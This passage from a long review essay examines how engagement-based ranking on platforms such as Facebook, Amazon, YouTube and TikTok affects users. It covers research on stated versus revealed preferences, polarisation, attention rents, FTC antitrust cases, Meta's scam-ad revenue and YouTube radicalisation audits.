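Users can try to correct the ranker themselves, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) works out what they would have to do and give up. In one of its examples, a person wants calm music while working and uses a service that plays one track after another. Suppose lively music would keep her listening for ten tracks and calm music for four. If she always accepts the calm music, she has to refuse the lively music more than 60% of the time before the calm music brings the service more listening. If lively music would keep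 her listening even longer, she would have to refuse it more often. Each time she refuses, she also misses some music she would have enjoyed.

### When likes and shares set the order

The user in that model harms only herself, but *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a feed in which each person's reactions change what everybody else sees. Its users want to know some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user starts with a rough private estimate, and each news item contains another. Both sets of estimates form a bell curve around the truth, so most are nearly right and a few are far off in either direction.

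Users can see which side an item is on before they click. Most prefer their own side, and they are also more likely to click on items near the top. After reading an item, a user may like or share it, but only if it comes close to the user's own view. The platform then updates the item's popularity, adding 1 for a click and a further η for a like or share, and puts the most popular items at the top for the next user. In the long run, the clicks on items at a given position y are roughly proportional to

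(1 + η × h(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) is the supply of items at that position and h(y) is how readily they attract likes and shares. Suppose h is 0.1 for a moderate item and 0.3 for an extreme one. When η is zero, the two get equal numbers of clicks. When η is 10, the extreme item gets twice as many.

Germano and colleagues measure misinformation as the average distance between the items people click on and the truth, and polarisation as the gap between what the two sides click on. In their simulations, raising the weight η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. Each user clicks on one item whatever the weight, but likes and shares rose, increasing total engagement, which is why a platform would choose a high η. Germano and colleagues interpret Facebook's 2018 rebuild of its feed as an increase in η. If the ranker also gives extra weight to reactions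 from like-minded users, engagement and polarisation rise further, though misinformation hardly changes.

These results depend mainly on the assumption that people with extreme views like and share more than moderates do. When Germano and colleagues instead make everyone equally likely to react, rewarding popularity more (raising η) moves clicks towards the truth, because most users' views are close to it. Misinformation and polarisation then both fall, while engagement still rises.

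The assumption has support for political news. Germano and colleagues cite a study by Eytan Bakshy and others of more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which the national and political news that users shared clustered at the two ideological extremes, while the sport and entertainment news did not. The same ranking formula might therefore damage what people read about politics without harming what they read about sport.

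The model also places the truth in the middle of public opinion, so extreme items are wrong by construction. This assumption fits poorly when a few outsiders are the first to notice a real danger. A ranker that promoted unpopular, extreme items could then bring readers closer to the truth. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may change when opinion is lopsided. Their "misinformation" is also milder than the word usually implies, since nobody in the model lies.

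The feed can go wrong even when no one acts on impulse, because it treats the most active users as representative of everyone. A committed partisan who shares an article after careful thought has the same effect on the feed as one who shares it in anger. This problem is separate from mistaking a person's impulses for her wishes, and a platform could fix either one without fixing the other.

### Learned attention to status, sides and outrage

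Neither model predicts which posts will hook people. The psychologist William Brady and three co-authors proposed an answer in *Algorithm-Mediated Social Learning in Online Social Networks* (2023). People learn much by watching others, and because they can't watch everyone, they favour what Brady and colleagues call PRIME information, which is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional.

In a small community these biases serve people well. People benefit from copying a respected hunter, and others' anger at a cheat helps them know whom to avoid. A ranker trained on engagement shows people more of such material because it gets reactions, but without the checks that once made it useful. Online, a person can gain prestige without skill, and outrage at a distant stranger doesn't help anyone judge their neighbours. Brady and colleagues call this a functional misalignment, because attention that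 evolved to help people cooperate now leaves them with a false picture of one another.

The process reinforces itself. Someone who sees a lot of outrage concludes that it is normal, and likes and shares reward those who join in. An earlier paper by Brady and other colleagues, *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), found that Twitter users whose outrage drew more approval went on to express more of it. That supports the part of the theory about learning from rewards. The theory can't establish whether rankers show people more outrage than they would otherwise see.

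This account also complicates the contrast between impulse and considered choice. Many people would, on reflection, defend paying attention to moral wrongs, and it isn't obviously a weakness like eating too many crisps. They might object to the false impression it leaves, but they have no way to notice it.

### The news young adults say they want

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) looked for a gap between what Americans aged 18 to 24 engage with and what they say they want. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality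 sources, but they hadn't engaged significantly more with such posts in the mock feed.

Twenty participants went on to an interview, where each used fifteen posts to build a news feed for an imaginary young person. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by the engagement they had originally received. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top. Participants talked most about balance and accuracy. One called the engagement-ranked feed a "war zone", and another recalled that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many more.

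These interviews can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who had one. In screening, 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks showed a gap, but the test was easy to meet. A person only had to react to a low-quality post and give that type of content no more than one coin. Someone with hardly any preference could qualify, because spreading ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts leaves six of them with one coin each.

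Four of the twenty people built feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so on purpose, thinking as a social media company would. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. Asking people like these two what they want wouldn't be enough to produce the feed they describe.

### Whether people mean what they say

The main objection to this argument is that people may flatter themselves when they state their preferences. When asked about their ideal feed, they describe what they wish they read, such as long articles about foreign policy, while their clicks show what they will spend time on. On this view, the gap that Kim and colleagues found is between what people do and what they think is respectable to say, and a platform that ranked by survey answers would bore its users.

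Kim and colleagues tried to stop participants from giving a flattering picture of themselves. They never labelled a post as divisive or unreliable, and they had participants build a feed for somebody else, so that nobody had to admit to liking gossip. The coin choices also matched the feeds that people built in the interviews better than they matched the engagement ranking, but the same bias could have shaped both. Choosing for someone else can also distort the results, because people may pick posts for others that they wouldn't choose for themselves. Kim and colleagues accept that true preferences may be impossible to establish, and claim only that choices made with time to reflect come closer to them than hurried reactions do.

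A stronger reply relies on what people do. Some users add break reminders to their own feeds or delete an app they had been using every day. They give something up by doing so, which is hard to explain as an attempt to impress a researcher. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms should use these actions as evidence. If many people leave as soon as a break reminder appears, their reflective selves had probably wanted to stop some time earlier. If requests for reminders increase as a company tunes its feed for engagement, the tuning is probably making people worse off. The defender of revealed preferences then has to say which behaviour shows what the user prefers, the hour of scrolling or the decision to block it.

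Deciding which preferences are a person's real ones takes a value judgement as well as evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. This often seems right, but a nurse who plans to study Spanish after a night shift and watches videos of dogs on skateboards instead may have been wrong when she made the plan.

Platforms can act without first working out whether each user's viewing reflects impulse or considered choice. Survey answers are far too scarce to train a ranker on their own, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a modest number would show whether the changes that lengthen sessions also leave people more satisfied. If they do, the company can keep learning from clicks, but if satisfaction falls as viewing rises, it has reason to give viewing time less weight.

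## The argument that dominant platforms rank for revenue at users' expense

A third group of critics blames market power, meaning a company's ability to raise its prices or let its product get worse without losing many customers. A company may learn from surveys that people like its feed less each year, but it has to act only if they might leave, and these critics think most of them can't or won't. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, and merchants stay on Amazon because the shoppers are. A platform in this position can rank the items that earn it money above the ones its users would rather see.

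Zuboff regards taking behavioural data as the harm, and expects smaller, competing companies to take just as much. The market-power critics see the harm as the difference between the ranking people get and the one a company would have to give them if they could easily go elsewhere. They therefore look to competition law and disclosure, while she wants to ban data extraction. Tim O'Reilly, who runs a technology publisher, draws this contrast himself in *Attention rents and how to avoid them* (2023), and worries more about how platforms direct people's attention than about the data they hold.

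### Privacy as a price

In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), Dina Srinivasan, a former advertising executive, told Facebook's history as a story about competition. When the site opened in 2004, it was one of many social networks, and it attracted people partly by being more private than MySpace. Only students with a university address could join, and the privacy policy promised not to use cookies to collect private information. In 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which published users' purchases on other websites to their friends, but it backed down after users protested. By 2014 MySpace had faded and Google was closing its own early network, Orkut. Facebook then announced that it would use people's browsing on other sites to target ads, and its users stayed.

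Competition lawyers usually look for signs of monopoly in prices, but Facebook charges its users nothing. Srinivasan argued that when a company tracks users more closely for the same service, their loss of privacy amounts to a price increase. In June 2026, some Facebook users with a similar claim asked an appeals court to revive their lawsuit, which alleges that Facebook's monopoly let it obtain their personal data without paying, according to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026).

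The timing fits Zuboff's argument as well as Srinivasan's. By 2014 the whole online advertising industry had learned from Google what behavioural data were worth, and many small firms with no market power tracked people across the web. Srinivasan's argument also doesn't explain what Facebook puts at the top of a feed, only how it came to collect more data.

### Measuring an attention rent

An economic rent is income beyond what a business needs to keep supplying its product, and companies can usually collect it only where competition is weak. In *Algorithmic Attention Rents*, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato argue that platforms collect rents through ranking. As a platform grows, it gains control over what people look at, and it can sell their attention to suppliers and advertisers instead of directing people to whatever suits them best.

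An invented example puts a number on this. Half of the people who search an online store for a kettle buy the first result, 30% buy the second and 20% buy the third. The store takes a $3 commission on every sale, and some sellers will pay extra to appear higher up. "Value" is what a kettle is worth to the shopper beyond its price.

| Place in results | Chance of purchase | Value, best order for shoppers | Value, order with ads | Extra payment from seller |
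|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | $10 | $5 | $2 |
| Second | 30% | $9 | $4 | $1 |
| Third | 20% | $8 | $10 | $0 |
| Average per shopper | | $9.30 | $5.70 | $1.30 |

The ads cost the average shopper $3.60 and raise the store's income per shopper from $3 to $4.30, so the store gains from them unless more than 30% of shoppers leave. It should therefore switch from the first order if it would lose a twentieth of its customers to a rival, but not if it would lose half.

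The usual objection is that users can easily switch to a competitor. Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024) reply in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* that people use a ranking because they can't inspect thousands of products themselves, so they may keep clicking on whatever the platform puts first. Someone who never scrolls down to the better kettle has no reason to think of leaving. But this reasoning isn't specific to dominant platforms, since the customers of a small online shop can't see what it has buried either.

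Because nobody outside Amazon knows what each product is worth to each shopper, Strauss (2024), in *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, uses the organic ranking as his standard. This is the order Amazon gives to products whose sellers haven't paid for the position. He and his co-authors analysed more than 2,000 Amazon searches, in which ads typically filled four of the five most prominent places. The ads that people clicked most were 17% more expensive than the equivalent organic results and about a third less relevant. People also gave less attention to price and relevance in those top places. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024) gives the example of a search for baby wipes that returned four ads before the first organic result, only one of which was among the top five products in the organic ranking.

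The organic ranking is an imperfect standard because it rewards past clicks and purchases. Amazon says that its early rankings favoured established products over newer and sometimes more helpful ones, and that it introduced ads partly to give the newer ones a chance. When people searched for USB cables, ads also showed them portable charging banks. Some of the lost relevance may therefore come from ads showing people new or unfamiliar products, though that doesn't obviously explain the higher prices. O’Reilly and colleagues want regulators to make platforms disclose the metrics they use to allocate attention, which would allow better comparisons.

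### The case against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, alleges that Amazon knew its ads were making search worse. Its *Complaint* (2023) quotes an internal admission that it was "almost impossible" for helpful organic results to beat "barely relevant sponsored content". It also alleges that Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told managers to accept more "defects", the company's word for irrelevant ads. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2023), the FTC says that advertising revenue "eclipsed the revenue lost by degrading consumers' shopping experience". *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising* (Yu, 2024) reports that Amazon's advertising revenue rose from $2 billion in 2016 to $47 billion in 2023, so any loss of shoppers can't have been large enough to hurt the advertising business.

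The FTC also accuses Amazon of using its ranking to keep rivals weak. If a seller offers a lower price on another site, Amazon can remove the seller's offer from the "Buy Box", which accounts for nearly 98% of its sales. It can also push products without a Buy Box down the search results, a demotion that does not benefit shoppers.

After a judge let the case proceed, an Amazon spokesman said the FTC's factual allegations are not true, Fortune (2024) reported. No court has yet decided who is right. The trial is due to start on 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025).

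### Doctorow's stages of decay

In a January 2023 essay about TikTok, Cory Doctorow, who thinks Zuboff believed too much of the industry's sales talk, described how a platform might get into this state. He called the process "enshittification".

A platform begins by treating its users well, often at a loss, so that they will join. Facebook mostly showed people their friends' posts. Once everyone's friends are there, leaving means losing touch with them, and the platform can start to favour its business customers at the users' expense. Facebook put publishers' articles into the feeds of people who hadn't asked for them, and sold advertisers cheap, closely targeted ads. Once publishers and advertisers depend on the platform too, it starts to treat them worse as well. Facebook showed publishers' posts to fewer of their own followers and charged to "boost" those posts. By the end, Doctorow says,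 everybody gets just enough to keep them from leaving, and the platform dies when a scandal or new rival finally makes them go.

In *Big Tech's "attention rents"*, Doctorow (2023) connected this account to the theory of O'Reilly and his co-authors, writing that "enshittification comes out of the barrel of an algorithm". A company can change its ranking algorithm gradually, without issuing a new contract or price list that people could object to.

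A second lawsuit against Amazon fits Doctorow's description of how platforms come to treat business customers. In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states accused the company of secretly overcharging its advertisers. Amazon had told advertisers that the winner of an ad auction paid one cent more than the next bid. The FTC alleges that Amazon added a hidden minimum price starting in 2019, and that by 2024 winners of its "Sponsored Products" auctions paid their full bid about 80% of the time.

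Amazon replies that the average cost per click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024. It also says that it gives increasing weight to relevance, and that about 92% of the ads it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid. The 92% figure is weaker evidence that Amazon puts shoppers first than it looks, because advertisers pay per click, so a more relevant ad can be more profitable even with a lower bid.

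Doctorow's final stage has the least support. Meta's advertising revenue and the time people spend on Facebook were still growing in 2025, more than twenty years after the site launched. He gives no timetable, so this doesn't refute him, but a platform can evidently stay in the middle of the process for a long time.

### What Meta would give up to show fewer scams

Social feeds are harder to judge than shop searches because a person who opens Instagram, unlike one who searches for a kettle, may want nothing in particular. Showing people a post that does them no good can also have a purpose. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) model an ad-funded platform whose most profitable ranking shows people some posts they would be better off without, because an audience encourages creators to make more.

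Ad ranking is a more direct test of the profit motive. A platform might weight comments heavily because it hopes to encourage friendly conversation, but an ad brings in a known sum of money, and nobody can argue that users want fraudulent ads. A company that can identify probable frauds and chooses how many to keep is weighing its revenue against its users' losses.

In November 2025, Reuters described such choices at Meta in an investigation by Jeff Horwitz, which is included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to internal documents, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which showed clear signs of fraud, and that these ads earned it about $7 billion a year. Users who clicked on a scam ad were likely to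 see more of them because the ad ranker treated the click as a sign of interest.

Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and the company banned only those it rated at 95% or more. If a ban were the only option, that threshold would make sense for a company that considered losing one honest advertiser as bad as keeping nineteen fraudulent ones. Meta charged suspects below the threshold extra in its ad auctions. It was also more lenient with big spenders, blocking a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

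In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted Meta's advertisers was not allowed to cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. According to an earlier document, Meta made about 26 times as much, $3.5 billion, every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. In 2022 Meta had classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and directed staff to concentrate on frauds that impersonated celebrities and major brands, which might upset advertisers. Advertisers could take their money elsewhere, which gave them more leverage over Meta than people who had lost their savings to a fake investment.

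Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he gave no corrected figure. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in eighteen months. He also said charging suspected scammers more had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue, which counts in Meta's favour. The company planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

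A second investigation, in December 2025, reported Meta's calculation that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned ads. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024, showing that Meta could halve the share within months. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had climbed back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had not ordered it to disband.

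This is strong evidence that Meta weighed revenue against harm to users, and often chose revenue. It is weaker evidence about how Meta treats posts, since ads are only a small part of the feed and Meta may treat the rest differently. It also doesn't establish that market power was the cause. An internal review in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Yet a federal judge had ruled in August 2024 that Google was illegally exploiting its dominance in search, as Fortune noted. If dominance alone explained lax screening, Google should have been no stricter than Meta.

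### The monopoly case against Meta

The FTC sued Meta in 2020, arguing that it had monopolised "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family, by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, after a trial. The FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the ruling, whatever it had been before, and Boasberg found that TikTok had become too close a substitute to leave out of the market. Friends' posts took up only 17% of the time people spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Much of the rest went on short videos like those on TikTok and YouTube. People also switched to TikTok and YouTube when Meta's apps failed in 2021, and to Facebook and Instagram when TikTok was briefly unavailable in the United States in January 2025.

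In October 2026, the FTC urged an appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Meta has told the court that friends now account for less than 15% of the posts in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

Critics can cite those percentages as evidence of the deterioration they describe, because Meta's ranking systems determine how many of their friends' posts people see. But the decline also fits the opposing view, since Meta rebuilt its feed to resemble a rival's and so acted as if it could lose its users.

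A company can also keep most of its users while its service gets worse, even if it isn't a legal monopoly. When researchers hid most of Facebook's ads, people spent hardly any more time on it. Perhaps the ads did them little harm, or perhaps they were already staying because they had nowhere better to go. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes measuring a platform's power by how much it can steer its users, which avoids the argument over which apps belong in the same market. By that measure, a platform with several rivals might still be powerful.

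More competition might even make feeds worse, because rivalry drives what Tristan Harris calls the "race to the bottom of the brain stem". When TikTok drew people away with an endless stream of short videos, Meta responded with its own. Breaking up Meta would create more companies competing in this way.

Whether competition helps users depends on which decision the companies are competing for. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's reflective self opens whichever app offers the more valuable session, so competition at that point rewards a good feed. Once the app is open, the company gains by making each video harder to leave, however many rivals it has. People who have lost money to a scam ad may well consider that before they open the app again, so competition could plausibly reduce scams, but it is less likely to shorten unplanned scrolling.

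## The defence: ranking gives users what they want

The companies that run the feeds deny that ranking works against their users. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Facebook's head of global affairs, made the best-known version of this case in *You and the Algorithm* (2021). He complained that critics, Zuboff among them, depict people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will", and compared the feed to a dinner for which one partner buys the food and the other cooks it. The full text, which SmartCompany republished, calls ranking "a dynamic partnership between people and algorithms". On the day the essay appeared, Facebook also gave users a way to switch to a chronological feed, according to City A.M.'s *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed*.

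Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* objected that Clegg assumed users are rational and make informed decisions. But critics who write about attention can accept most of his comparison of ranking to cooking with ingredients the user supplies. They agree that users' behaviour shapes the ranking, but complain that the algorithm learns from what people choose on impulse.

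Six months later the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents suggesting that Facebook's 2018 ranking change had made users more hostile. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesperson replied in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed. That is true, but a ranking change could still make a feed angrier. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, was franker. He said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

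Defenders also make four testable claims: people would leave a feed that made them miserable, advertisers avoid appearing beside toxic content, people who watch extreme material seek it out, and users value these services highly.

### Retention and satisfaction surveys

Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, set out the company's position in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). He admits he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and says the company doesn't want viewers to regret the time they spend watching. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos they give four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so YouTube uses a model trained on the answers to predict how everyone else would have rated the videos. Asked in an interview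 with Tubefilter (2021) whether total watch time or retention mattered more, Goodrow said satisfaction came first, "after responsibility".

A survey can detect regret that clicks miss, so this partly answers the complaint about impulse. But viewers rate one video at a time, and someone could give five stars to each of twenty videos and still regret spending the evening watching them. The measure also counts minutes, so a ten-minute video with four stars adds five times as much valued watchtime as a two-minute video with five. Mozilla argues that YouTube continues to put engagement ahead of well-being, and Goodrow gives no weights that would let an outsider check whether it does.

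YouTube doesn't always give people what they say they want, either. Goodrow points out that YouTube would still rather not recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even though a viewer may be very satisfied with it. Human evaluators rate such material, and YouTube uses a model trained on their ratings to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the site's rules. The policy is sensible, but by adopting it YouTube concedes that satisfying viewers isn't enough.

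Some evidence suggests that bad material drives people away. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Facebook's two-year test of switching off its demotions also suggested this. But both cases concern material that many viewers dislike. The need to retain users protects them less from videos they enjoy one at a time but regret watching in large numbers, since the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model keeps coming back until the average session is worth nothing.

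### What advertisers will pay for

Goodrow also argues that borderline videos cost YouTube money. The site bars many of them from carrying ads, and many advertisers choose not to appear beside the rest, so YouTube often earns no ad revenue when people watch them.

If so, the lost revenue did not keep them out of people's recommendations. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans' watch time on the ones it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. A model that predicts viewing doesn't account for advertisers' distaste unless somebody builds it in. A video without ads may also keep a person on the site long enough to watch one with ads.

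Advertisers care most about what appears beside their own ads. A platform can often satisfy them by moving the ad without changing the order of the posts, as X does when it keeps brands away from sensitive posts. Advertisers also accept plenty of angry content. The Wall Street Journal gave the example of a BuzzFeed article on Facebook about things that almost all white people are "guilty of saying", which drew tens of thousands of comments and shares. Such a quarrel may not break any rules. Finding out whether hostile posts are profitable on balance requires experiments that remove them.

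### The YouTube rabbit hole

Researchers have mostly used YouTube to test the claim that people seek out extreme content. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that the site might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Critics feared that its recommendations led people down a "rabbit hole", from ordinary videos to steadily more extreme ones.

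In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues looked for such movement in more than 72 million comments on 349 channels. They studied mainstream media channels and three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who argue about subjects such as race and IQ. The alt-lite entertains white-supremacist ideas but disowns them, and the alt-right embraces them. The team followed people who in 2017 had commented only on videos from the two milder communities. Of those it could still trace in 2018, about 12% commented on an alt-right video, most of them on just one or two. About 5% of people who had started on media channels did so. Roughly 40% of the alt-right's commenters in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the milder communities.

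Comments go back many years, so this method could detect slow migration. It couldn't show why anyone moved, and it missed the many viewers who never comment. People in the three communities also commented more often than media audiences did, so they had more chances to be counted as commenters on an alt-right video.

To examine the ranker, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations in mid-2019 and simulated a person clicking on them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following five channel recommendations, the simulated person reached an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations, this happened about once in 2,000 attempts. None of the recommendations were personalised, and the team declined to make bold claims about the algorithm's role.

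Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 instead of comments. Far-right channels' share of viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. But far-right videos were no more common late in a session than early in it, or in long sessions than in short ones. One would expect them to be more common in both cases if each recommendation were more extreme than the last. Far-right viewers were also three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites, which suggests that they came to YouTube with those tastes.

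The records also showed that the page a person had open just before a far-right video was an outside website 41% of the time and another YouTube video 36% of the time. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treated YouTube's homepage, at 8%, as a route separate from recommendation. But YouTube personalises the homepage too, so the ranker may have contributed to about 44% of far-right views. The same calculation gives 41% for centrist videos and 51% for mainstream left-wing ones, so the ranker did not especially favour far-right videos.

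These records covered only desktop computers and didn't show which recommendations people had ignored. A test limited to single sittings would also miss small changes to someone's homepage from week to week.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used data on what 1,181 Americans were recommended in 2020 as well as what they watched. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment, who often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw such videos recommended. The data don't show how the subscribers first found the channels, and some may have done so through earlier recommendations.

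None of these designs compares what people watched with what the ranker alone would have given them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made that comparison with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. For each of 125 people, most of them far-right viewers, four bots watched the same 60 videos from the person's viewing history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, another a random sidebar video and the third a random homepage video.

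The bots that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan, on average, than those of the bot that copied the person. The gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers and small for centrists. When bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lingered on the homepage.

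This is the best evidence that YouTube's ranker wasn't pulling people further than they were already going, but it doesn't explain how they started going in that direction. The people whose histories the bots copied had already been choosing among YouTube's recommendations, so the method counts any earlier influence as the person's own preference. Real viewers may also pick the one lurid suggestion out of thirty, which a bot clicking at random will usually miss. Findings from bot studies can also become outdated. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of that platform reproduced poorly and that their findings were valid only for a short time.

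Both the 2020 survey and the bot experiment came after YouTube had begun demoting borderline videos, and both teams acknowledge that changes the company made in 2019 may have affected their results. If so, the results support the defence less than they seem to. They would show that a ranking algorithm is fairly safe after its owner has stepped in to demote certain videos, which is close to what the critics were asking for.

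The idea that people seek out extreme content also takes their demand for it as given. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, asked whether audiences lead producers or follow them. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in 2021 and again a year later about their willingness to support groups that break the law or use violence for a cause they share. They had usable YouTube histories for 52 people who had become markedly more extreme and 286 whose views had stayed about the same. The 52 watched videos with 7% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. The channels they watched most intensively, which included CNN, Fox and MSNBC, produced videos with 40% more anger than other channels.

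Among those who became more extreme, a rise in angry videos from such channels tended to come about three days before a rise in angry viewing, and rises in angry viewing also tended to come before rises in angry videos. That would fit a loop in which producers make angry videos, see them succeed and make more. But the evidence is thin. The 52 people's exposure to anger fell by about 30% over the year in which their views hardened. Only 6 of the 24 timing tests reached statistical significance, even though the table reports the most favourable time lag for each. The study also had no data on recommendations.

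Nearly all of this research is American, and its findings may not hold everywhere. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), for example, describes structural asymmetries in YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan argues that rabbit holes, where they exist, come from the algorithm and its users reacting to each other, rather than from either alone. He thinks researchers are not close to observing the whole process.

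### A small and heavily exposed audience

Drawing on this and similar research, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that public debate exaggerates how much harmful content people see and how far algorithms are to blame. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites around the 2016 election. David Rothschild, a co-author, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people who come to YouTube for baking videos to end up at Nazi websites.

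Budak and colleagues also show that large numbers can mislead. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the News Feed. Counts of shares and comments can also mislead, because what people share differs from what they read. Among links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7% of clicks went to fake-news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data.

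Critics reply that averages hide the people who matter most. Violent extremists may be one person in a hundred thousand, too few to show up in an average. Far-right channels had a tiny share of YouTube's audience in the 2016–2019 records, but that still came to about 335,000 Americans in a typical month. Budak and colleagues largely agree. They want platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers, and to be accountable for the subscriptions and payments that let extremist producers reach and profit from these users. Outsiders may find this hard to check because, according to *Misinformed about misinformation*, platforms have been cutting off researchers' access to data.

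Showing that this audience already wanted the content doesn't excuse the ranking. If a man subscribes to a white-supremacist channel and YouTube reliably shows him its next video, he is getting what he wants, but the people he might harm have no say in what he is shown.

Budak and colleagues also limit their argument to false and extremist content. They set aside divisive and alarmist posts and effects on mental health, though much of the criticism of engagement-based ranking concerns them. Divisive posts could still be common in a feed with hardly any extremism.

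### What people would pay to keep an app or lose it

Economists have estimated what social media is worth to people by paying them to give it up. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook in a 2020 paper, one of several that found users value these services highly. Defenders can fairly ask why anyone would demand money to give up something that was bad for them. But the same research also found that social media could harm well-being.

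In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked each student how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students who had named that amount or less. A student who exaggerated therefore risked missing a payment they would have accepted.

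Next they asked for each student's price if all the other participants at the same university had also been asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have every participant's account deactivated, including their own. They told students this would happen if two-thirds of the university signed up.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
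| Payment users want to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users want when other participants have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| What students would pay for everyone to leave, counting non-users | $43 | $9 |

So the average TikTok user wanted $55 to give up the app alone but would have paid $24 to be rid of it along with everyone else. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's existence. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, express the difference by writing u(x, X) for a student's well-being, where x is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, and X is the share of other people who use the app:

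value of using the app = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the app existing = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

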